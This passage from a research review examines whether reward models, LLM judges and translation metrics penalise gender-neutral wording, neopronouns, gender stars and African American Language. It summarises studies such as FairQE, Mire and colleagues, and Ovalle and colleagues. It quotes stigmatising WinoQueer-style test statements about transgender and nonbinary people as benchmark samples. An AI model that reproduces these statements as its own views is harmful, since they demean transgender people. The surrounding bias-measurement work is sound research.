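Five models, two of which share training data, are too few to establish a trend, especially one noticed only after seeing the results. Scoring the neutral pairs with the rest of the 27 models would be an easy way to check it.

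### Do language-model judges react to neutral wording?

Developers also use ordinary chatbots as judges to compare or grade answers. These judgments can then serve as preference data for a reward model, so a judge's pronoun preferences could matter too. There is less evidence about these judges, and none of it directly compares a gendered answer with its neutral version.

In the study closest to this question, *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to write persuasive texts for a male or a female recipient. GPT-4o then compared the two versions on 19 qualities, including warmth, directness and formality, on a scale from −3 to 3. It rated the texts for women as more affectionate and polite, and the texts for men as more direct.

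The researchers tested whether GPT-4o was simply reacting to words such as "woman". They replaced gendered terms with neutral ones such as "human" in the texts by one of the models, Llama 3.3, and had GPT-4o score the texts again. The 19 average scores stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for political arguments.

This is good evidence that gendered words did not cause the differences in style. But the correlation could still be 0.99 if the judge generally scored neutral wording higher, because it scored each text relative to its partner, and Pauli and colleagues neutralised both. If neutral wording raised every text's warmth score by 0.2 points, the difference between the two texts in a pair would stay the same.

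A rank correlation would also miss a shift that did not cancel out. If three qualities had average scores of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, and the rewording raised each score by 0.2, the order would not change and the correlation would be exactly 1.

The result for messages is even weaker. Only 11% of those written for women and 13% of those written for men contained a gendered term, so most messages were identical in both runs. The arguments are a better test, since 98% of those aimed at women and 73% of those aimed at men contained such terms. To find out whether the judge prefers neutral wording, a researcher would have to ask it to choose between the original and neutralised versions of the same text.

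*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for judges' biases automatically. It rewrites the worse of two answers to appeal to a suspected bias, checks whether the judge now wrongly picks it, and uses the judge's explanations to identify further biases. One experiment started from five social biases, including a "pronoun bias" towards answers with "he" or "she". After one round with three small judges, the system had found many biases about things like length and complexity, but social biases were "almost nonexistent".

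That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure pronoun bias. Lai and colleagues list the new biases the search found but give no error rate for the pronoun rewrites it started from. They also checked each candidate bias on questions about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code, where one answer is right. A slight preference for "he" would rarely make a reward model score a wrong maths answer above a right one, but it could still decide between two equally good replies about a doctor.

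Language models can judge a sentence differently when it states the speaker's gender. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, asked nine language models whether sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair. Most of the models said "fair" more often when the sentence described the speaker as a non-binary person than when it described a man. For GPT-4o Mini, the gap was about 10 percentage points. However, the study tested judgments of fairness, and a model could call more claims by non-binary people fair without scoring answers that use "they" any higher.

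### Role nouns and rephrasing

The evidence above covers only pronouns and explicit gender labels. No published study appears to have tested whether reward models or judges prefer "firefighter" to "fireman", or whether they favor a sentence reworded to avoid a pronoun over one with "he". This gap is surprising because a chatbot can use these forms where "they" would be unclear.

*Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), which studies language models' use of gendered and reformed language, lists 52 sets of role nouns, each with a neutral, a feminine and a masculine form. A researcher could use these sets to test a reward model, for example by scoring three versions of an answer that differ only in whether they say "chairperson", "chairwoman" or "chairman".

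The scores could reflect how common a word is as well as its gender. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to what is "the greatest thing ever". More common words tended to score higher, even after an adjustment for how positive they were. If that also holds inside full sentences, "foreperson" could score lower than "foreman" because it is rarer, while "firefighter" might not have this disadvantage. The words in some of the 52 sets also differ in more than gender. "Meteorologist", the neutral counterpart of "weatherman", sounds more expert, and "emergency medical technician" is much longer than "ambulanceman".

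## Are neutral forms penalised in languages with grammatical gender?

Models that score translations usually penalise neutral forms. Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 of them, and eight scored gender-neutral Italian, Spanish and German translations lower than gendered ones, although the English source left the person's gender open. This result is more consistent than the one for English reward models, whose scores for "they" varied from model to model. But the models tested were translation metrics, not chatbot reward models, and the neutral translations often differ from the gendered ones in more than gender.

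### Why neutral wording costs more

"Working as a teacher makes me happy" does not reveal the speaker's gender. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, give four Spanish translations:

| Version | Translation |
|---|---|
| Masculine | Trabajar como profesor me hace contento |
| Feminine | Trabajar como profesora me hace contenta |
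| Neutral, light edit | Trabajar como docente me hace feliz |
| Neutral, paraphrase | Trabajar como persona que enseña me procura mucha alegría |

The English writer needs no special wording to be neutral, but the Spanish writer has to replace both the noun and the adjective, because "contento" agrees with the speaker's gender. "Docente" is neutral only without an article, since "una docente" refers to a woman. The paraphrase, which means "working as someone who teaches gives me a lot of joy", takes nine words instead of six.

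French has the same difficulty. Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) explain in *FairTranslate* that a French noun passes its gender on to articles, adjectives and some verb forms. The English sentence "The nurse has come" is the same whatever the nurse's gender, but in French the word for "nurse", its article and the participle ("venu" or "venue") all change with gender.

In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) counted the gendered words in 1,500 translated sentences per language. They found between 3,977 and 4,363 each in German, Italian and Spanish, or nearly three per sentence. A sentence remains gendered if the translator neutralises only some of these words.

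### How translation developers use quality scores

Quality estimation metrics score translations without a reference translation. They work much like reward models, with the source sentence as the prompt and the translation as the answer. Most are neural networks trained to match human quality ratings, but developers can also use a standard prompt called GEMBA to ask a general language model for a score from 0 to 100.

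Translation developers use the scores much as chatbot developers use rewards. They discard low-scoring sentence pairs from web text before training, use the scores as a training signal, and choose among a finished system's translations with best-of-N selection, which they call reranking. A small penalty for neutral wording could therefore have an effect at each of these three points.

### Scores for professional neutral translations

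Zaranis and colleagues tested seven neural metrics from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families. They also tested the language models Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o with the GEMBA prompt.

Their test sentences came from mGeNTE, a collection that Savoldi and colleagues built from European Parliament proceedings. For each language, 750 English sentences leave people's gender open and another 750 state it. Every sentence has a gendered translation and a neutral one. Professional translators wrote the neutral versions, with instructions to change only the references to people. For example, "the European citizens" is "los ciudadanos europeos" in the gendered Spanish translation and "la ciudadanía europea", roughly "the European citizenry", in the neutral one.

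For sentences that leave gender open, Zaranis and colleagues considered scoring fair if the ratio of neutral to gendered scores was at least 1. The ratio was significantly below 1 for every metric except Mistral 7B and the two versions of MetricX. The gap was largest in Spanish.

Within the CometKiwi family, the preference for gendered translations grew with model size. The smallest model, CometKiwi 22, is also a year older than the other two, so its training may explain some of the difference. But the preference also grew between the XL and XXL models, which both date from 2023. A developer who switches to a larger metric for its accuracy may also get a larger penalty on neutral wording.

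Mistral 7B, one of the exceptions, could rarely distinguish correct gender forms from wrong ones, so its even scores are probably not a sign of fairness. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that MetricX's scores hardly change after small edits because its developers added training examples in which professional translations get a perfect score. Yet when the English sentence stated a person's gender, MetricX 23 XL scored the correct form higher 88% of the time, so it can distinguish gender forms even though it has no significant preference for gendered over neutral ones.

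### What happens in filtering and reranking

Zaranis and colleagues measured these effects only for feminine and masculine translations. Their results for neutral forms stop at the scores.

In a test of data filtering, CometKiwi 23 XXL scored feminine and masculine Italian translations of English sentences that left gender open. A typical cut-off of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the feminine ones, although each pair differed only in gender. Neutral translations could be filtered out in the same way. If a gendered translation scores 0.81 and the neutral version scores 3% less, the neutral version scores 0.786 and is left out of the training data. The number of neutral translations a real filter would remove depends on how many score close to the cut-off, which nobody appears to have measured.

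The reranking results are harder to read. A translation model called TowerInstruct wrote 50 candidates for each sentence in six languages, and a CometKiwi model chose among them. The researchers then compared how often the chosen translations contained the feminine and the masculine forms. On their index, zero means equally often and negative numbers mean more masculine forms:

| Method | Index |
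|---|---|
| No reranking | −45.67 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 22 | −46.84 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL | −43.47 |

Both changes are small compared with the imbalance before reranking, and the earlier scores don't predict them. CometKiwi 23 XXL had the stronger preference for masculine forms when the translations differed only in gender, but reranking with it made the output slightly less masculine. The 50 candidates differ in many other ways, which may affect the score more than gender does. A penalty on matched pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how reranking will change the output, and this is presumably true for neutral forms too.

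A reranker also can't choose a neutral translation that the system never wrote. Jourdan and colleagues gave four language models 806 English sentences that called for inclusive French forms such as the pronoun "iel". When simply asked to translate, the models produced such forms in at most five sentences. When the prompt asked for an unbiased translation and described the forms, the best model produced them in 86. Neutral rewording without new forms is easier, but Savoldi and colleagues found that models often wrote a gendered translation right after correctly labelling the source as needing a neutral one. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) found that translation systems and language models still mostly default to masculine forms, with Dutch as a partial exception. For now, the shortage of neutral candidates may limit neutral output more than the scores do.

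### FairQE, an attempt to remove the penalty

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, wrapped an existing metric in a set of language-model prompts meant to correct its gender bias. For a sentence that leaves gender open, the procedure has four steps:

1. A language model looks for words in the source that refer to people, such as "doctor", and finds the matching words in the translation. If it finds none, the metric's own score stands.
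2. A second prompt produces the missing masculine, feminine or neutral versions of the translation by swapping individual words.
3. The metric scores the original translation and all the new versions. Separately, a language model compares them and gives the original its own quality score, under instructions that valid differences in gender must not affect it.
4. A formula blends the metric's score with the language model's score. The more the metric's scores vary between versions, the more weight the language model gets.

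The formula first takes the gap b between the metric's highest and lowest scores. With the researchers' settings, the language model's weight is

w = 5b / (1 + 5b)

and the final score is

w × (language model's score) + (1 − w) × (metric's score)

Sentences that state a gender add a second term, for cases where the metric scores the wrong form higher.

Suppose a metric scores the masculine version 0.78, the feminine 0.76 and the neutral 0.74, while the language model scores all three 0.95. Then b is 0.04 and w is one-sixth. The masculine score rises to 0.808 and the neutral score to 0.775. The gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.033, and the ratio of neutral to masculine rises from 0.949 to 0.959.

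As the example shows, blending shrinks the gap but cannot close it if the language model scores all versions equally, because it only multiplies the gap by 1 − w. The ratio can reach 1 or above only if the language model scores the neutral version higher. The prompt allows the model to prefer a neutral version that sounds most natural, but does not require this.

The published ratios fit this pattern. Jang and colleagues used the same mGeNTE sentences as Zaranis and colleagues. They also tested GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that asks a language model to list and grade a translation's errors:

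| Metric | German | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.964 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.971 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| FairQE with CometKiwi 22 | 0.980 | 0.969 | 0.973 |
| FairQE with MetricX 24 L | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

No ratio reaches 1. FairQE raised all six of the ratios it could have raised, but by very different amounts. In Spanish, it removed almost three-quarters of MetricX's shortfall from 1 but barely changed CometKiwi 22's ratio, which went from 0.9689 to 0.9693.

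The table also weakens the case for MetricX. Zaranis and colleagues found no significant penalty in the 2023 versions, but all six ratios for the 2024 versions are below 1. Jang and colleagues report only averages for this comparison, so it's unclear whether a ratio as close to 1 as 0.992 differs from 1 only by chance. A ratio near 1 also means different things on different scales, so the table is more useful for seeing how FairQE affects each metric than for judging which metric is fairest.

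Averages can also hide overcorrection. In one Spanish example, the first step detected the word for "adventurers" in the feminine ("aventureras") but not in the masculine ("aventureros"), which Spanish speakers also use for mixed groups. The masculine translation kept its score of 0.7605, while the feminine one rose from 0.7467 to 0.8420, so a preference for the masculine became a much larger preference for the feminine. The same could happen with neutral translations if the first step detects people more or less reliably in them than in gendered ones.

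Improving fairness with FairQE does not seem to reduce accuracy. When FairQE was used with CometKiwi 22, a combined measure of agreement with human ratings of English–German translations rose from 0.743 to 0.812. GEMBA-MQM scored slightly higher, at 0.830.

### Is the penalty for neutrality or for paraphrase?

A neutral translation is often a rephrasing, and some rephrasings are worse translations, for which a lower score would be correct. Zaranis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neutral versions go beyond minimal edits, but they still consider the comparison meaningful.

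Examples from mGeNTE show that the objection is serious. One English sentence begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The neutral Spanish version begins "Hay pensionistas que están a favor", which makes the much weaker claim that "there are pensioners who are in favour". For "the European citizens", the neutral German version has "die europäische Bevölkerung", the European population, which includes people who aren't citizens. The Italian version has "le popolazioni residenti sul suolo europeo", the populations living on European soil. A metric that is sensitive to lost meaning should score these sentences slightly lower.

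Translators don't agree on the best neutral wording either. When three professionals neutralised the same 200 sentences, they produced identical versions in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), a study of GPT's translations into Italian, found that judgments of whether a neutral translation is acceptable are subjective and depend on how used people are to such wording. Most neural metrics learn from human quality ratings, which may also be affected by raters' unfamiliarity with neutral wording.

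There is some evidence on the other side. Most of these metrics also score feminine translations below masculine ones when only a few endings differ, so they react to gender even where there is no paraphrase. However, a metric could favour masculine over feminine forms without penalising neutral wording. The 2023 versions of MetricX provide more relevant evidence. They did not score the neutral translations significantly lower, as a good metric should have if those translations were clearly worse. But a metric that hardly reacts to small edits might also miss a small loss of meaning.

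Paraphrase probably explains part of the penalty, but the existing results can't show how much. One test would be to score light edits, such as "docente" for "profesor", separately from full paraphrases and see whether the penalty remains when only a word or two changes. Another would be to reword the gendered sentences just as heavily while keeping them gendered. If their scores fell by the same amount, neutrality would not be the cause. No published study appears to have run either test. FairQE can't settle the question because its second step forbids paraphrase, so it could produce the "docente" sentence but not the one with "persona que enseña".

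If metrics penalise neutrality itself, developers should add more highly rated neutral text to the metrics' training data. If the penalty is for clumsy or inaccurate rewording, they should improve the translations instead.

### Can language models judge neutral translations?

Language models can recognise gender-neutral translations quite well. Piergentili and colleagues asked five models to label the mGeNTE translations as gendered or neutral. GPT-4o was right up to 95% of the time in German and about 91% of the time in Italian, compared with 81% for an older purpose-built classifier in Italian. Models did better when they first listed each phrase about a person and marked its gender, but worse when they also had to decide whether the gender matched the English source. Savoldi and colleagues adapted the method to check translations written by language models, and GPT-4o agreed with human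 labels on 92% of 1,000 examples.

A model that can recognise neutral wording may still score it unfairly. When Zaranis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate translation quality without mentioning gender in the prompt, it rated gendered translations higher than neutral ones. A developer could add the neutrality label to the reward as a separate term, but Piergentili and colleagues point out that the label doesn't measure how natural or accurate a sentence is. A translation system could therefore receive the label for awkward sentences.

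It's doubtful that current quality judges can catch awkward neutral forms. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) compared a language-model judge with a human evaluator on English-to-Polish translations. Their scores correlated fairly well on completeness (0.77) and on preserving the structure of the source (0.58), but barely on clarity (0.20) or linguistic correctness (0.14), which are the qualities most at risk when a translator avoids gender. Because there was only one human evaluator, the low agreement could reflect that person's inconsistency rather than the judge's.

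### Gender stars, schwas and dotted endings

Some writers change word endings instead of avoiding gendered words. German has the gender star. In Italian, an asterisk or schwa can replace the final vowel, so "bambino" or "bambina" (child) becomes "bambin*" or "bambinə". In French, a dot can join the two endings. Jourdan and colleagues translate "This dietitian is known", said of someone who uses "they", as "Ce.tte diététicien.ne est reconnu.e".

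No published study appears to have measured whether scoring models penalise these forms. The neutral translations in mGeNTE avoid them, so the results from Zaranis and colleagues and from FairQE don't apply. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether models can write the Italian endings, but not how models score them.

*FairTranslate* comes closest to testing this. Jourdan and colleagues scored French translations with COMET, a metric that compares a translation with a reference. The average was 89.7 for sentences about men, 88.6 for sentences about women and 85.8 for sentences that called for inclusive forms. The lower score for the last group mostly reflects a mismatch between ordinary French and an inclusive reference, rather than a penalty for inclusive French, because the translations hardly ever contained inclusive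 forms. A system that ignored the singular "they" in nearly every sentence lost fewer than four points out of 100, so training on such a score would do little to teach it to use "iel".

The prompts given to language-model judges provide reasons to expect a real penalty. FairQE's prompt includes a standard list of translation errors, among them spelling, punctuation and character encoding. The judge deducts one point out of 100 for each minor error and five for each major one. If it counted every dotted word in the French sentence as a spelling mistake, it would deduct between 3 and 15 points. FairQE tells its judge not to deduct points for valid gender differences, but the GEMBA prompt has no such rule. It reserves a score of 100 for "perfect meaning and grammar", and the model has to decide whether a gender star is grammatical.

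*Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues) already provides the material for a direct test in German. It contains English passages with three professional German translations each: one with neutral rewording, one with the gender star and one with a newly invented ending. If a metric scored the star version well below the reworded one, the symbol would be the likely cause, since both versions avoid assuming anyone's gender.

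## Do reward models penalise other non-standard grammar?

Reward models consistently penalise African American Language when a program generated the dialect text, but not when people wrote it. A reward model that marks down any non-standard language could also mark down "xe" or the German gender star, regardless of what it has learned about gender. There are no direct scores for the gender star, so dialect scores are one of the closest substitutes available.

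Speakers of African American Language can leave out "is", use "be" for habitual actions ("he be working") and use two negatives where mainstream English has one ("ain't nobody"). Some researchers call it African American English or African American Vernacular English.

### Dialect text made by rules

Mire and colleagues removed the programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. They converted all three into African American Language with two sets of ten rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

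They first checked whether 17 reward models could still pick the better answer. Every model did worse on the dialect versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average drop of 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a user asks how to "kill the lights in my room". BTRM-Qwen2-7B correctly scored the instructions higher when the answers were in mainstream English. In the dialect version, it gave a higher score to a refusal that treated the request as dangerous.

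Errors like this could make a chatbot less useful to people who write in the dialect. But they don't show that the models prefer standard English, because both answers were in dialect. Some of the errors may also occur because the rules for converting text into dialect changed one answer more than the other. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", the correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". The wrong answer, "22.5", stayed the same because it contains no words, and a small InternLM2 model scored it higher. In four of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues list, the worse answer was only a few words or digits long.

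Reward models also lose accuracy when the wording changes within standard English. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, including paraphrases and typos. A reward model they trained in the usual way lost 5.0 points on ordinary chat items and 6.6 on harder ones when a language model paraphrased the text. Those figures come from a different model and mix of items, but they suggest that a 4-point loss is about what any rewording might cause.

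Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second term to the training loss:

(score − target score)² + α × (score − score of a paraphrase)²

The second term grows when an answer and its paraphrase get different scores. With α set to 10, the average loss on chat items across all the alterations fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, but accuracy on the original items also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. The training used only paraphrases, yet the model also became more robust to other changes. A developer who wanted the "he" and "they" versions of an answer to score the same could train on those pairs instead of paraphrases.

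### Do the models prefer standard answers?

Mire and colleagues compared each standard text's score with that of its dialect translation. All 17 models scored the standard versions higher on average, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. If the score differences follow a bell curve, the standard version scored higher in about 67% of pairs for the model with the smallest effect and 85% for the model with the largest.

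They then tested whether the models would favour dialect answers when the prompt was also in dialect. None did. The average effect in favour of the mainstream English answer was 0.62 when the prompt was in mainstream English and 0.57 when it was in dialect. On this evidence, training with these reward models would push a chatbot to answer in mainstream English even when the user writes in dialect.

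### Dialect that people wrote

The results look very different for human-written text. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which the dialect version came from tweets, other online text or transcribed speech, and a person wrote the mainstream version. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the dialect version and two had no clear preference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of the dialect, with an average close to zero.

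Of the 12 dedicated reward models, five favoured the dialect, five favoured mainstream English and two favoured neither. Four of the five models trained with DPO favoured the dialect. One reason may be that implicit rewards partly correct for rarity. The fifth, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, had the strongest preference for mainstream English of all 17 models, but the weakest on the machine-translated text. The results of the two tests therefore differ for individual models as well as in overall direction.

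A second analysis of the human-written texts gave equally mixed results. Mire and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how closely each text resembled African American Language, then compared that estimate with the reward. Nine models gave lower scores to texts that more closely resembled the dialect, and eight gave higher scores. This analysis compares texts about different subjects, so it is weaker evidence than the matched pairs.

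One explanation for the contrast is that the rules produced unnatural text. Speakers of the dialect judged the grammar rules to be at least 91.4% accurate, but linguistics students who speak it rated the respelled text 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The converted answers contain "pussen" for "person", "ufenize" for "euthanize" and "tops" for "types". Both a reward model and many speakers of the dialect might penalise such spellings as errors.

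The other explanation is that the human-written test was too far from normal use to reveal a penalty. Most of the texts were tweets, which the models scored without a prompt, and tweets in any dialect are unlike a chatbot's usual answers.

Other language models do react to dialect when tested on most of the same tweets. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate 2,019 of these pairs on 12 traits. All three rated the mainstream versions as more articulate, with effect sizes of about 0.59 to 0.69. Most of the gaps grew when the models saw both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect rose by about half. Reward models usually score answers one at a time, while language-model judges often compare two directly, so judges may penalise dialect more. However, the models rated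 traits such as articulation and politeness, and a text can seem less articulate without being a worse answer.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites an argument from earlier research that artificial dialect makes bias look smaller than it is, and uses 17,479 real tweets instead. It split each tweet into a beginning and a continuation, and measured how predictable the dialect continuation and its standard equivalent were to six language models. The standard continuation was more predictable to all six, even after a beginning in dialect. The preference for standard English was strongest in tweets with features such as double negatives.

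But a Gemini model had produced the standard text by translating the tweets, and language models may simply find another model's prose easier to predict than a person's tweet. Predictability is also different from reward. When the researchers asked the models to choose the better continuation, Phi-4 picked the standard one 59.9% of the time after a dialect beginning, but Gemma 3 picked the dialect one 63.4% of the time.

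### Dialect in the question

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Elle used 1,200 reasoning problems from ReDial, a dataset in which speakers of the dialect rewrote standard problems, and scored the correct answer after each version with ten reward models of 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The two scores differed significantly for eight of the ten models, though they would be equal on average if a model responded only to meaning. Five of the eight scored the answer higher after the standard question, and three after the dialect question.

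The direction also depended on the task. Averaged across the models, answers to algorithm problems scored higher after standard questions, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher after dialect questions. Scores for mathematics answers showed no clear difference. None of these effects was larger than 0.25.

Some individual models had stronger preferences. Dividing a model's t statistic by the square root of 1,200, the number of pairs, gives its effect size. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen 3 had a t of 14.42, which implies an effect of 0.42 in favour of standard questions. The same calculation gives 0.31 in favour of dialect for an Allen Institute for AI model built on an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The institute's reward model built on the base version of Llama leaned towards standard questions, which suggests that the starting model can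 affect the direction of the preference.

The dialect's vocabulary does not seem to be the problem. When Elle scored tokens on their own, those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts, such as "regardless". But the tokens also differ in meaning, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would score dialect and standard versions of the same sentence.

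### Can the two studies be reconciled?

They mostly measure different things:

| Test | What differs | Source of the dialect text | Models favouring standard English | Models favouring dialect | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, dialect prompts | The answer | Rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | The whole text, with no prompt | Tweets, other online text and speech | 6 | 9 | 2 |
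| Elle | The question | Speakers rewriting standard problems | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Both tests with human-written dialect gave mixed results, and only the test with dialect text produced by rules gave a uniform result. This suggests that unnatural text accounts for much of the penalty that Mire and colleagues found. It doesn't prove it, because the tests differ in other ways and no reward model appears in both studies.

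Elle's result is also harder to connect to training, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. A reward model can therefore give lower scores after dialect questions and still rank the answers to each question correctly. In reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't choose the question, so this gap should have little effect on how it writes. The gap would matter if a developer filtered training data by comparing scores across prompts, because answers to dialect questions could then be over- or under-represented.

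Comparing answers to a fixed prompt is closer to what happens in training, but that comparison used the least natural dialect. A better test would have speakers write dialect answers to ordinary chatbot prompts, alongside mainstream versions of the same answers. Mire and colleagues call for a dataset of this kind. For now, the evidence for a general penalty on natural dialect is weak, though many individual models score it differently from mainstream English.

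### From dialect to gender-neutral wording

Singular "they" is standard English, so even a clear penalty for dialect would be weak evidence of how reward models score it. If a reward model scores a sentence with "they" below the version with "he", a general penalty for non-standard grammar is unlikely to be the reason, unless the model's preference data came from people who still consider singular "they" a mistake.

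Neopronouns are a closer case, but they resemble dialect in vocabulary rather than grammar. "Xe will examine you" has the same structure as "she will examine you", with a rare word in place of a common one. The closest equivalent in the dialect tests is a respelling such as "deh" for "the", which also replaces a very common word with an unfamiliar spelling. Mire and colleagues applied the grammar and spelling rules together, so their scores don't separate the effects of the two. Scoring them separately would help, because a penalty caused mostly by spelling would be more reason to worry about "xe" and "hir" than one caused mostly by grammar.

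The gender star, the Italian schwa and French dotted endings resemble the respellings even more, since they change how ordinary words look. But all the dialect evidence is in English, and people do write "Akademiker*innen", unlike "ufenize", which is a by-product of the rules. A reward model may have been trained on carefully edited text containing the German form and learned to treat it as normal.

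A dialect can also affect almost every sentence of an answer, while a neopronoun may appear only once or twice. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examined the stereotypes that 12 language models associated with speakers of African American English. The associations were stronger in texts with more dialect features, and their strength varied a lot from one feature to another. If reward models behave similarly, the effect of rewriting a whole answer in dialect is a poor guide to the effect of changing one pronoun.

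Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models were biased against anything non-standard, using other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with added noise. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English adequately explained the stereotypes. They seemed to come from associations with the people who speak this particular dialect.

These tests measured how language models judge speakers, not how reward models score answers. But if the same is true of reward models, a penalty for dialect would not extend to neopronouns just because both are non-standard grammar. A reward model could still penalise neopronouns because of what it associates with the people who use them, and dialect scores can't show whether it does.

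## How are texts about transgender and nonbinary people scored?

The evidence is mixed. In models trained on preference data in 2023, hostile statements usually received a higher implicit reward when they were about transgender or queer people than when about cisgender (not transgender) people. But in a 2026 study, most of the chatbots tested called a statement fair more often when it was about a nonbinary person than when it was about a man.

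Neither result shows whether a scorer gives higher scores to gender-neutral wording. "Sam fixed the printer before they left" uses neutral wording but expresses no view about anybody, while "Nonbinary people are mentally ill" expresses a prejudice without using a pronoun. A reward model could score the first sentence fairly and the second far too highly, or the reverse, and a developer would need different training data to fix each problem.

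### Hostile statements and implicit reward

Ovalle and colleagues studied two sizes each of Pythia and Llama at four stages of training, for a total of 16 models. The stages were the original language model (the base model), the base model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), the base model after DPO, and the SFT model after DPO. The team calculated implicit rewards from the eight models trained with DPO.

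The statements came from WinoQueer, a community-sourced collection of stigmatising texts about LGBTQ people. The procedure had four steps, which the researchers applied to 15,600 pairs:

1. Take a statement such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and make a copy about cisgender people.
2. Place each version after a prompt that names both groups and asks "what is more likely?"
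3. Calculate the implicit reward of each version, leaving out the constant β.
4. Count the version with the higher result as the one the model selects.

A model with no preference would select the version about transgender, nonbinary or queer people half the time. Seven of the eight models selected it significantly more often:

| Model | DPO on the base model | DPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 58% | 51% |
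| Pythia 6.9B | 72% | 61% |
| Llama 7B | 83% | 78% |
| Llama 13B | 74% | 92% |

The transgender version of a hostile statement can be selected even if training made that version less likely. Suppose DPO cuts the probability of the transgender version by 40% and that of the cisgender version by 60%. The implicit rewards are then −0.51 and −0.92, so the transgender version is selected because its reward is higher.

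### Could the question format produce the result?

The test's design could produce some of the measured preference for the transgender version. Both answers are hostile, and the model can't reject both. WinoQueer's statements express prejudices specific to LGBTQ people, so the cisgender version is often something hardly anybody says. If a model treats the prompt as a question about which prejudice is more common, the transgender version is the better answer. Dividing by the starting model's probability removes any such preference that model already had. But DPO also trains models to answer the question they are asked, which could strengthen the preference.

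The group labels are also a problem, because one side of the comparison combined "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer" and "lgbtq", while the other used only "cis" and "cisgender". Many queer people are cisgender, and many transgender people are men or women, so the comparison doesn't separate nonbinary people from everyone else. Combining the labels could also hide large differences between the groups. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a Dutch version of the test for ordinary language models, reports a bias score of 88% for sentences about transgender people and 19% for sentences about queer people.

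The format probably isn't the whole explanation, since all eight models received the same kind of prompt and their selection rates ranged from chance to 92%. Still, models can respond differently to the same odd prompt, as reward models did on WinoGender. These rates are reasonable evidence that preference training treated the two groups differently in this test, but weak evidence of how a reward model would score an ordinary answer about a transgender person.

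A better test would compare hostile and respectful statements about the same group. A researcher could measure the gap in score between "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and "Transgender people are as good at their jobs as anyone else", then do the same for cisgender people. A smaller gap for transgender people would mean that the model penalises hostility towards them less.

### What the same models wrote

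Ovalle and colleagues also had all 16 models continue 90,000 prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid and". The prompts combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of disclosing an identity. A classifier then labelled each continuation as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the person. The table gives the share of negative texts about gender-diverse people minus the share about men, women, boys and girls, in percentage points:

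| Model | Base | SFT | DPO on the base model | DPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO on the base model narrowed the gap for both Pythia models, barely changed it for Llama 7B and more than doubled it for Llama 13B. DPO after SFT did not narrow the gap for any of these models, though for Llama 13B most of the widening had already happened during SFT.

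The implicit rewards do not predict these changes well. Llama 13B after SFT and DPO selected the hostile statement about the minority group in 92% of pairs, the highest rate, but DPO widened its gap by less than one point. When DPO started from the base model, Pythia 6.9B selected the hostile statement in 72% of pairs, yet its gap narrowed by more than three points. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the selection rate and the change in the gap is only 0.31, which could easily be chance.

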